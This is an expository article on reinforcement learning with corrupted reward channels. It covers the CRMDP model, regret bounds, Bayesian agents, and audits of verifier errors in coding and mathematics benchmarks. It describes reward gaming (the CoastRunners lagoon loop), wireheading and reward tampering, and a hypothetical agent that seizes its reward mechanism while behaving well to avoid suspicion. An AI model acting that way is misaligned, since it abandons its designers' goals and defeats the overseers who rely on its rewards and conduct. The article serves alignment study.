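# Reinforcement learning with corrupted reward channels

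## The problem: learning from a reward reading that can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score, the reward. The designers pick a reward that stands for something they want, such as a won game or a clean house. But the agent receives only a number, through a channel such as a sensor, a scoring program, or a person pressing a button, and that channel can fail. If it always reads far too high in the same situation, ordinary training will tend to steer the agent into that situation and keep it there.

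Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formalized this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), distinguishes two rewards. The *true reward* reflects what the designers want, and the agent never sees it directly. The *observed reward* is the reading the agent receives. The two may well agree in most states, but the problem arises in the states where they differ.

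### States, actions and returns

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the agent is in some *state*, a full description of its situation (for a household robot, perhaps just which room it is in). It takes an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that picks the action. It may involve chance and may depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. The *return* is the total reward over time. Many algorithms discount it, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

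A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these into one mathematical object. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

The agent usually starts without knowing T or R and has to estimate what it needs from experience. Q-learning, a classic method, keeps a table with an estimate of the return from taking each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves the entry for the last state and action slightly towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the largest entry for the new state. In simple settings the table converges to the right values, and the agent then only has to pick the action with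 the largest entry in its current state.

In an ordinary MDP, the reward function R both defines success and generates the data from which the agent learns. Q-learning's convergence result concerns only the rewards in that data. If they differ from the rewards that define success, Q-learning still converges, but to the wrong values.

### Four ways for a reading to go wrong

Everitt and colleagues open with four examples, and only the first of them has actually happened.

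One example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, and is described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent they trained found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure in terms of reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way so that an agent can start learning before it first reaches the goal. These rewards can change which policy is best unless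 they take a special form (roughly, one in which the rewards around any closed loop cancel out). The lagoon targets gave new points on every lap, so their rewards did not cancel out.

In the second example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, or triggers a software fault, and gives it the maximum reading. The reading is wrong because the hardware or code fails in that one place, not because someone wrote a bad rule.

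In the third, an intelligent agent takes over its own reward channel and sends itself the maximum reward. This is usually called *wireheading*.

The last example comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a human and an agent act together. The agent receives no reward signal and has to infer the reward function from the actions of the human, who knows it. If the agent systematically misreads the human's action in one state as a wish to stay there, it will conclude that the state is much more desirable than it is and act on that belief.

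These four systems would each need a different repair. Researchers often distinguish reward *gaming*, where the agent exploits a flaw in the rule, as the boat does, from reward *tampering*, where it interferes with the process that computes or delivers the reward, as the wirehead does. The 2017 paper deliberately sets this distinction aside. In all four cases, the agent can reach certain states where the evidence consistently and greatly overstates the state's value to the designers. The *reward corruption problem* is to learn to do well, or nearly well, by the true reward from data that may be wrong in this way.

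The model covers many kinds of failure. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds side effects, avoidance of supervision, and reward functions learned from mediocre expert demonstrations. The drawback of this breadth is that a model that leaves out the cause of an error also leaves out any clues the cause might have provided about where to look for it.

### From wireheading to ordinary bugs

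The worry predates the model and first concerned agents far more capable than the boat. Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, raised it in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which is about AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser that no real computer could run. He thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or hack its reward feedback directly. He expected AIXI to resist hacking it, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because doing so would do little for long-term survival. His later survey, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), again lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the questions that arise once such a machine is operating in society.

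Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, were less hopeful that agents would resist tampering with their reward. They imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they arrive. Suppose a reward-maximising agent gives probability P to the box being there, and expects a reward of r̄ per step, between 0 and 1, if it leaves the box alone. Using the box yields an expected reward of at least P per step, because a working box can deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. Leaving it alone yields at most P × r̄ + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better when P > 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that gets 0.8 per step without the box will switch to it once it is about 83 percent sure the box exists.

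The need to survive does not stop a reward maximiser from tampering with its reward. Ring and Orseau considered agents whose code the environment can overwrite. They argued that, in a simplified case, the optimal reward maximiser sets its reward to 1 and then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to stay intact. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a similar concern about an agent that understands its situation. Such an agent could see that controlling the reward mechanism gives it the maximum reward at every time step, whether or not it satisfies any human request, and could behave well in the meantime to avoid suspicion. Both arguments concern idealised or hypothetical agents. They show what a pure reward maximiser would have reason to do if it could, but not how close any trained system comes to being one.

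In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong rewards have general causes, which affect even quite limited systems. A robot can only check its work through imperfect perception, so a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes. Larger programs have more bugs. A reward function that is itself a neural network may give absurdly high values to some inputs. A measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions may stop tracking it once an agent is rewarded for increasing it. For example, bleach consumption is a decent proxy for cleaning, but not if a robot is rewarded for each litre it uses. Any reward, even the score in a board game, also has to be stored in a physical device that an agent could in principle reach. They added that an agent that has found an easy source of high reward won't be inclined to stop. The field still lacked a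 single model that covered the boat, shower and wireheading examples and allowed proofs about all of them, and Everitt and colleagues set out to provide one.

### Why this is worse than noise

Reinforcement learning copes well with noisy rewards. Suppose a sensor adds a random error to each reading, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. A single reading is unreliable, but the average of a hundred independent readings has a standard error of 0.03, and for ten thousand it is 0.003. An agent that keeps sampling its options will eventually rank them correctly, because the observed reward is an *unbiased* estimate of the true one, meaning that its errors average to zero.

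The shower sensor gives the same wrong reading of 1 on every visit, so averaging over visits doesn't reduce the error. More experience helps when readings are noisy, but here it makes the problem worse because the agent grows more confident in the wrong reading.

The second difficulty, which probably matters more, is that a maximiser seeks out the highest readings instead of sampling evenly, and a reading may be the highest because an error has inflated it. Everitt and colleagues observe that in all their examples the corrupt states coincide with the states the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption fell on states at random. Such errors also go uncorrected, because in standard reinforcement learning the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If its reward sensor breaks in the shower, the agent has no other evidence of the shower's value.

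In a small experiment in the same paper, Everitt and colleagues ran Q-learning on a grid of 25 tiles. Most tiles have a reward of 0.1, one goal tile has a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The agent can move or stay put. They ran the experiment a hundred times for a million steps each, with one action in ten chosen at random so that the agent would keep exploring. The agent averaged 0.923 in observed reward and 0.0085 in true reward. With four goal tiles instead of one, the average true reward was still only 0.0092. A million steps gave the agent ample time to find the goal tiles on so small a grid, but the difference between 0.9 and 1 was enough to keep it on the corrupt tile almost all the time.

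### The model

A CRMDP is an MDP with one part added. The MDP has finite sets of states, actions and rewards, with the rewards between 0 and 1, a transition function T, and a true reward function R(s). The added part is the *corruption function* C, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the reading. With the state written as a subscript, the observed reward in state s is

R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)).

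Where the channel works, C_s(r) = r for every r. In the shower, the sensor always reads 1, so C_s(r) = 1 for every r. A state is *corrupt* if its observed reward can differ from its true reward. For the boat, the true reward might depend on its final position or finishing time, and C raises the observed reward on the loop in the lagoon. The wirehead's corrupt states are those in which it has already seized the channel. Rewards depend only on the state. This loses no generality, because the state space can be enlarged to record the latest action.

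One can also describe the same environment with two reward functions, R for the true reward and R̂ for the observed reward, and leave the corruption function C implicit as the map from R to R̂. Everitt and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent. The pair is often easier to picture, as two columns of numbers. The corruption function makes it easier to state assumptions about the channel separately from assumptions about the task, for instance that the kitchen sensor is accurate whatever the true reward in the kitchen is.

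The agent sees the states it passes through, the actions it takes and the observed rewards. A policy in a CRMDP is a rule that turns this history into a next action, and the true rewards never enter the history. (The model takes for granted that the agent knows which state it is in and that the corruption function stays fixed, two assumptions that real systems can violate.)

To judge a policy, the paper uses *regret*, the shortfall in true reward against the best policy for that environment. Write μ for a particular CRMDP, and let G_t(μ, π) be the true reward that policy π can expect to collect in μ up to time t from a given starting state, that is, the expected value of R(s_0) + R(s_1) + … + R(s_t). Then

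Reg_t(μ, π) = max over π′ of G_t(μ, π′) − G_t(μ, π).

The comparison policy π′ is chosen with knowledge of μ, which the agent does not have. The agent knows only that μ belongs to a *class* M of CRMDPs. The class is defined by a collection of possible transition, reward and corruption functions, any combination of which might be the real one. *Worst-case regret* is the policy's largest regret in any member of M. Analysts use regret to evaluate the agent, but the agent cannot compute its own regret because that would require knowing μ.

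### A house with five rooms

The definitions are easiest to understand through an example small enough to work out by hand. A robot in a house can move from any room to any other in one step, or stay in a room for any number of steps.

| Room | True reward R(s) | Observed reward R̂(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Living room | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 0 | 1 |

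The robot tours the house, notes the five readings, and settles in the shower, where the reading is highest. From then on it observes a reward of 1 at every step but earns a true reward of 0. A policy chosen with knowledge of the true rewards would stay in the kitchen and earn 0.8 per step, so the robot's regret is 0.8 per step, or about 800 over a thousand steps. Four of the five sensors work perfectly, but this doesn't change the outcome. A robot that chose a room at random would earn an average true reward of 0.4 per step, which halves the regret.

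The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the shower sensor is repaired and reads 0, but the kitchen sensor breaks and reads 0 instead of 0.8, the error is nearly as large as before. Yet the robot now settles in the living room and loses only 0.2 per step. When the kitchen sensor works, a reading that is too low in any other room does no harm, because the robot would not stay there anyway. A reading that is too high is also harmless until it passes the kitchen's 0.8. The robot will not stay in a hall that reads 0.7, but it will stay there permanently if the reading rises to 0.81.

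The table shows the true rewards, but the robot sees only the readings in the right-hand column, which would be the same in each of these three houses. In house A, the shower sensor is broken, as above. In house B, every sensor works and the shower is worth 1, perhaps because the owners want it scrubbed. In house C, the shower is also worth 1, but the kitchen sensor is broken and the kitchen is worth 0. For a robot that stays in one room, the long-run regret per step is as follows.

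| Stay in | House A | House B | House C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Living room | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the class contains only A and B, the kitchen is the safest room, with a worst-case regret of 0.2. If C is added, the kitchen becomes the least safe of the three rooms and the living room becomes the safest, even though it is not the best room in any of the houses. The readings are the same in both cases, and only the set of errors the robot must allow for has changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the class allows every true reward function and every corruption function, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the maximum possible.

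## Why no agent succeeds without an assumption about the errors

Everitt and colleagues compare their bound on worst-case regret to the "no free lunch" theorems for optimization, according to which no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. It assumes that the class M places no limit on the true reward and corruption functions, and that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Then for every policy π, every starting state and every time t,

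worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any policy.

The bound applies even to policies that remember everything, choose at random or have unlimited computing power.

### The mirror environment

The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻. The two have the same states, actions and transitions, but the mirror turns the true reward upside down:

R⁻(s) = 1 − R(s).

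A state worth 0.8 in μ is worth 0.2 in μ⁻. The mirror also has its own corruption function, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), which undoes the flip and then applies the original error. The observed reward in the mirror is therefore

C⁻_s(R⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is exactly the reading in μ. Because M allows every combination of true reward and corruption, it contains μ⁻ whenever it contains μ.

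Everything the agent sees has the same probability in both environments, so any policy behaves the same way in both and visits the same states equally often. But at every step the two true rewards add up to 1, so over t steps

G_t(μ, π) + G_t(μ⁻, π) = t.

(This counts steps 1 to t. The reward in the starting state is the same for every policy and drops out of the regret.)

Let B and W be the highest and lowest expected returns of any policy in μ, and let G be the expected return of π in μ. The policy that does worst in μ does best in the mirror, where its expected return is t − W. The regret of π is therefore B − G in μ and (t − W) − (t − G) = G − W in the mirror. These add up to B − W, so the larger is at least half of B − W. If μ is the environment in which B − W is largest, then B − W is also the highest regret that any policy could have anywhere in the class, and π has at least half that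 regret in μ or its mirror.

In the five-room house, the numbers per step look like this.

| Stay in | Reading | True reward, original | True reward, mirror | Regret, original | Regret, mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bedroom | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Living room | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

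In the mirror house, the shower reading is correct and the other four are wrong. The two regrets in each row add up to 0.8, so lowering the robot's regret in one house raises it by the same amount in the other. The lowest regret it can guarantee across both houses is 0.4, which it gets by staying in the bedroom or by choosing a room at random.

Ruling out a house whose four sensors fail in exactly this pattern, however far-fetched it is, already takes an assumption about the errors, and the theorem concerns agents that have none. Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, because if every corruption function is possible, nothing connects the observed reward to the true one. If all true reward functions and all corruption functions are equally likely, each room has an expected true reward of 0.5 whatever its sensor reads, so all policies perform equally well on average. *Verifier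 Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for language models that learn from a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects their outputs.

### Can any agent beat a random one?

Everitt and colleagues sum up the theorem by saying that without an assumption about the corruption, "no agent can outperform a random agent". The theorem itself is weaker, since it allows one policy to have as little as half the worst-case regret of another. How large the difference can be within that limit depends on the environment.

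Suppose there are n states, and the agent can move to any of them and stay there. An adversary can choose an environment in which every sensor always gives the same number. The agent then learns nothing from its readings, so the expected share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on the true rewards. These shares add up to 1, so at least one state has a share of 1/n or less. The adversary gives that state a true reward of 1 and all the others 0. A policy that knows the true rewards earns 1 per step and the agent earns at most 1/n on average, so the agent's regret is at least 1 − 1/n per step.

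An agent that chooses a state uniformly at random never does worse than this. If the best state is worth r, the average over all n states is at least r/n, so the regret is at most r(1 − 1/n). Uniform choice is therefore the best policy by the worst-case standard, and the summary is right for environments of this kind. Its advantage over the worst policy, whose regret is 1, shrinks as the number of states grows. The lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.8 per step with five rooms and 0.99 with a hundred.

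The factor of two describes the best policy exactly only when there are two states. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same case to illustrate a similar theorem. If the reward might be in either of two states, an agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value wherever the reward is. The theorem extends this to any sufficiently varied set of possible reward functions, because no policy can perform well under both a typical reward function and its inverse.

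However, "random" has to mean random over states, not over actions. In another example from the 2017 paper, one action leads to state 1 and all the others lead to state 2. With ten actions, an agent that picks actions at random spends nine-tenths of its time in state 2. If all the true reward is in state 1, its regret is 0.9 per step. An agent that divides its time equally between the two states has a worst-case regret of 0.5 per step, so it outperforms the agent that picks actions at random.

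The theory of partial monitoring, which studies learners whose feedback need not reveal how well they are doing, calls problems like this "hopeless". *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies finite games by how fast regret must grow over t steps in the worst case. Apart from trivial games, where it is zero, regret grows roughly as t^(1/2) in "easy" games and as t^(2/3) in "hard" ones, so regret per step shrinks towards zero in both. In hopeless games, the feedback cannot distinguish between actions that might each be best, and regret grows in proportion to t. Algorithms for hopeless games can still differ in their regret per step, as *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) points out. For example, a regret per step of 0.8 in a five-room house is better than 1, but more experience will not reduce it further.

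### A few errors can be enough

Everitt and colleagues next consider much easier conditions, which rule out most of the errors. At most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and high rewards are plentiful (for example, at least half the states where errors are possible have a true reward of at least one half). They then ask how well two idealised agents would do.

Both agents are Bayesian. Each starts with a *prior*, which gives every environment in the class a probability above zero, and updates it as readings come in. The *RL agent* picks the policy with the highest expected observed reward, while the *CR agent* picks the one with the highest expected true reward. The CR agent uses readings only as evidence, so it has no reason to go to the shower if it learns that the sensor there is probably broken. Exact versions of both agents usually take too much computation,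 but Q-learning converges to the RL agent's behaviour in simple settings, and one can see cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as an attempt to build a CR agent.

The CR agent can do badly even when errors are few. Everitt and colleagues prove that, whenever two or more states may be corrupt, some class of environments meets all the friendly conditions and still gives both agents a long-run worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states in which errors are possible. True rewards in this class range from 1/n to 1, so no policy could do worse.

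In an example with n = 6, the possible rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and at most two states are corrupt. The agent visits all six states and gets these readings.

| State | Reading | True reward if all readings are honest | True reward if 1 and 6 are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 4 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 5 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
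| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |

The RL agent settles in state 6, and so does a CR agent whose prior favours uncorrupted readings. Both environments fit everything the agents have seen, and both belong to the class. The swapped environment has only two corrupt states and the same six rewards as the original, so high rewards are just as common. In the swapped environment, the agents earn 1/6 per step while an informed policy earns 1 in state 1, so their regret is 5/6.

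A more suspicious prior does not help the CR agent. If it distrusts very high readings and settles in state 4, its regret is again 5/6 in another environment in the class, where state 4 is really worth 1/6, state 1 is worth 1, and the other four readings are correct. If it is so suspicious that it settles in state 1, where the reading is lowest, its regret is 5/6 when every reading is correct. For each state the agent might prefer, the class contains an environment with the same readings in which that state is the worst.

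This argument works only if the agent settles on one state, so the proof for the CR agent assumes that, after seeing all the states in some environment, the agent believes one of them is strictly better than the rest. Almost all priors meet this condition, though some very uniform ones may not. The proof for the RL agent doesn't need the condition, because the construction gives exactly one state a reading of 1.

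An agent that ignores its readings, picks one of the six states at random and stays there does better in the worst case than the two Bayesian agents, which learn from theirs. High rewards must be plentiful, so the true rewards average at least 7/12 and the random agent's expected regret is at most 5/12, half that of the Bayesian agents. The theorem proves only that some class of this kind defeats the CR agent, not that every such class does.

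### What the prior can and cannot do

A Bayesian would reply that worst-case regret is the wrong standard. The CR agent maximises expected true reward under its prior, so it minimises expected regret under that prior. If the swapped environment is very unlikely, the agent's large regret there should count for very little.

The two environments in the table are enough to check this. Let w be the probability that states 1 and 6 are swapped. State 6 has an expected true reward of 1 − 5w/6 and state 5 always has a true reward of 5/6, so state 6 is the better choice when w is below 20 percent. At w = 5 percent, staying in state 6 has an expected regret of only about 0.04 per step. Between 20 and 80 percent, the agent should choose state 5 and accept a guaranteed regret of 1/6 per step. These choices are sensible, and choosing a state at random would do worse in expectation at every value of w.

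The reply justifies how the agent decides, but it doesn't explain where w comes from. Both environments give the same probability to every possible sequence of readings, so Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, and the ratio between them never changes. An agent that starts out believing a swap is 19 times less likely than honest readings will still believe this after a million visits to each state, so it can't correct the number if the designers got it badly wrong. The agent's performance therefore depends on whether the assumption about the errors in its prior is right.

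Bayesian agents can also fail because of their priors, even when every reward reading is correct. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples for AIXI, the idealised agent from Hutter's 2005 book. AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct the bias of its prior, so the bias persists indefinitely. The "dogmatic" prior, described in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), can keep an agent from exploring at all. For instance, the agent may strongly believe that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever, so it never departs from that policy to check. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding exploration can ease this problem. Exploration would not help the CR agent above, because it has already visited all six states and no evidence exists that would correct it.

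A general-purpose prior probably does not remove the need for specific assumptions about the errors. The usual candidate is a formal version of Occam's razor, which favours simple hypotheses. It probably favours working sensors over many elaborate patterns of false readings, but a sensor that always reads 1 is also very simple to describe, and so is one that subtracts the true reward from 1. Even without corruption, a simplicity prior can be of little help. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) considers programs that look for the maximum of an unknown function by testing one point at a time. Under a simplicity prior, the expected number of tests still grows in proportion to the number of points, as it does in the worst case.

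### The same problem in human behaviour

If the reward channel is unreliable, an agent might instead infer what people want from what they do, which is the aim of inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this approach runs into the same difficulty. The paper models a person with a reward function R for the person's preferences and a *planner* f, which turns those preferences into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π = f(R), and has to recover R from it.

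Without some restriction on f, the observer can't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any R, there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward, and this planner combined with R explains the behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann then apply the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. An observer who knows nothing about the person's rationality is like an agent whose reward channel may be corrupt in any way, so whatever policy it follows on the person's behalf, its worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. More observation would not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows the person's policy perfectly.

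A person who competently pursues R also behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite, −R, and is perfectly bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the same action fits two reward functions that are exact negatives of each other. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them.

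Armstrong and Mindermann also examine whether a preference for simple explanations would pick out the right one. Turning a pair into its mirror image takes only a short instruction, so the two are about equally complex in any reasonable programming language, and simplicity can't reliably separate a person's preferences from their opposite. They further argue that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. They think the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex, because it has to specify many biases in detail.

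That last step is weaker than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. A detailed account of someone's biases could be long and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. But the mirror image doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that behaviour and simplicity don't determine what a person wants.

People judge each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody could learn them from observation alone. The designers of a reward channel also need assumptions from outside the data, but they can often justify theirs more easily, because they can inspect a sensor, read the code that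 computes the score, and test both in situations where they already know the right answer.

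## Choosing an assumption about the errors that can be defended

The assumption that designers make about the errors determines which methods they can use. Researchers have built methods on at least four such assumptions.

| Assumption | What it promises | What would refute it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some states are safe and at most q others are corrupt (Assumption 12) | Readings are right in every safe state and in all but q of the rest | A wrong reading in a safe state, or more than q corrupt states | Cross-checking several sources, or quantilization if there is only one |
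| Random misreadings at fixed rates | All wrong outputs are equally likely to pass, and all right ones equally likely to fail | Error rates that vary with format, difficulty or stage of training | Estimating the noise and removing it |
| A limited number of false readings over time | The total stays below a known limit, even if an adversary picks the moments | False readings that keep coming at a steady rate | Learning that tolerates an adversary |
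| True reward is smooth and errors are abrupt | A wrong reading stands out from those of similar states | Real jumps in the true reward, or a wide region of wrong readings that agree | Flagging states that differ sharply from their neighbours |

The broken shower sensor in the five-room house shows how far these assumptions differ. The sensor gives false reward readings in only one room, so the assumption of at most one corrupt state holds. But it does so at every step the robot spends in the shower, so no limit on the number of false readings can hold. A fixed error rate doesn't fit either, because the error always occurs in the shower and never elsewhere. Whether the smoothness assumption holds depends on which rooms count as similar.

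### Assumptions 12 and 14

Assumption 12 divides the states into safe and risky ones. The observed reward equals the true reward in every safe state and in all but at most q of the risky ones. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a robot's safe states might be those in which it is back in the lab, where its makers have made sure that the channel works. The assumption rules nothing out if designers name no safe states and set q to the number of states, and it rules out all corruption if they set q to zero. Its value therefore depends on how well they can defend their list of safe states and their choice of q.

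Assumption 14 concerns the environment instead of the errors, and states precisely the other favorable conditions under which both Bayesian agents failed. The agent can get from any state to any other in finite expected time, so there are no traps. Every state has an action that keeps the agent there. High reward is also common, in the sense that for every x between 0 and 1, at most a fraction x of the risky states have a true reward below x. Together these conditions exclude needle-in-a-haystack problems, such as one where the observed reward is 0 in every state, including the only valuable one, whose sensor is broken.

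If the shower really is worth 1, the five rooms are worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which just meets the condition on high rewards. If it is worth 0, the house fails, because no risky state may have a true reward of 0. The grid from the Q-learning experiment fails by much more. With one goal tile, 24 of its 25 tiles are worth 0.1 or less, but the condition allows at most half to be worth less than 0.5.

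Everitt and colleagues include Assumption 14 because it is convenient and makes their negative results stronger, and they don't present it as realistic. They say that the agent typically can't stay put outside toy problems and bandits (problems in which the agent repeatedly picks from a set of options). They defend the condition on high rewards a little more, arguing that rewards may be sparse in practice but there are usually many ways to get them.

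They also considered a simpler assumption, that the observed reward is never more than some small ε away from the true one. This would nearly remove the problem. Let s* be the state with the highest true reward and ŝ the state with the highest reading. Then

R(ŝ) ≥ R̂(ŝ) − ε ≥ R̂(s*) − ε ≥ R(s*) − 2ε,

so an agent that settles wherever the reading is highest loses at most 2ε per step, with no new method at all. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption because all four of their opening examples violate it. The shower reads 1 and is worth 0, so ε would have to be 1 and the guarantee would be worthless. The assumption suits verifiers no better. A verifier that gives either 0 or 1 cannot make a small error.

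### What the framework takes for granted

The 2017 paper ends with open questions, several of which concern its formal model. These include what happens if the state is hidden or the signal that identifies it is corrupt, if the number of states is infinite, or if the corruption function changes over time and the agent can influence it. These questions matter more now that the agent is often a language model and the reward comes from a verifier. In that setting, the state is roughly the prompt plus the text written so far.

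Several of the proofs need the agent to be able to visit every state, which a finite set of states allows. A model that chooses among 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 10^500 possible outputs of 100 tokens. This number is finite, but any training run will try only a tiny fraction of the outputs. The model has to generalise, so a reward for one wrong output also makes similar wrong outputs more likely.

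It is also hard to say what q should count. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. One of them, an audit, found a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. This is a single bug, but it corrupts an enormous number of outputs because a model can word its solution in many ways. A designer could instead estimate the share of the untrained model's outputs that are corrupt. That share is measurable, but training can change it.

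The assumption that the agent knows its state probably holds better for a language model answering a question, which sees the whole text, than for a robot with imperfect sensors. It holds less well for a coding agent, which sees only part of the machine it works on and may not know which tests will grade it.

A rule-based checker stays the same until someone edits it, so a fixed corruption function is a reasonable assumption unless the agent can edit the checker. Even then, the assumption can be kept formally by adding to the state a record of whether the agent has taken control of the channel. If the robot in the five-room house can rewire all the sensors to read 1, there are now ten states, five with the original sensors and five with the rewired ones. The corruption function is then fixed, but six of the ten states are corrupt (the five rewired rooms and the original shower), so q is no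 longer small. Feedback that the agent can influence therefore needs its own methods.

### Audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from real projects, with hidden tests that determine whether a model's fix passes. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems, mostly tests that reject working solutions. In 35.5 percent, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that was not in the problem description. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description left out.

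The 59.4 percent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose from those the model often failed. About 82 of these were faulty, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. The selection also makes false acceptances hard to find. When a test passes wrong fixes, the model tends to appear to solve the problem, and the audit left out problems the model appeared to solve.

At the time, OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew this recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent.

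This audit found that some tests were too strict and others covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the fault for 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), and the agent-based review did so for 4.1 percent (about 30 tasks). Two careful reviews of the same tasks therefore differed by more than a factor of two on the errors that inflate a score, and neither examined the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. A designer who takes q from an audit should leave a wide margin.

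### Mathematics verifiers and reward models

Verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based verifiers on model answers from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o supplied the correct labels, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99 percent of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers on average, and 78 percent on the hardest dataset. They did worse on the outputs of stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule.

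A verifier's configuration can matter as much as the choice of verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference.

Published error figures often have different denominators. The false-positive rate ρ0 is the share of *wrong* outputs that the verifier accepts, whereas precision, the figure above 99 percent, is the share of *accepted* outputs that are right. At the same precision, the false-positive rate can be much higher when the model is usually right. Take 1,000 outputs, a precision of 99 percent, and a verifier that accepts 86 percent of right outputs. If 500 outputs are right, the verifier accepts about 4 of the 500 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 0.9 percent. If 900 are right, it accepts about 8 of the 100 wrong ones,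 a rate of 8 percent.

Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* (2025) found 38.5 percent of about 226,000 rejected responses to be correct. This figure needs similar care because it is a share of rejected responses, while the false-negative rate ρ1 is a share of correct responses. If a checker with the same 38.5 percent share makes no false acceptances and rejects 200 of 1,000 responses, it rejects 77 of the 877 correct ones, a false-negative rate of 9 percent. If it rejects 600, the rate is 37 percent.

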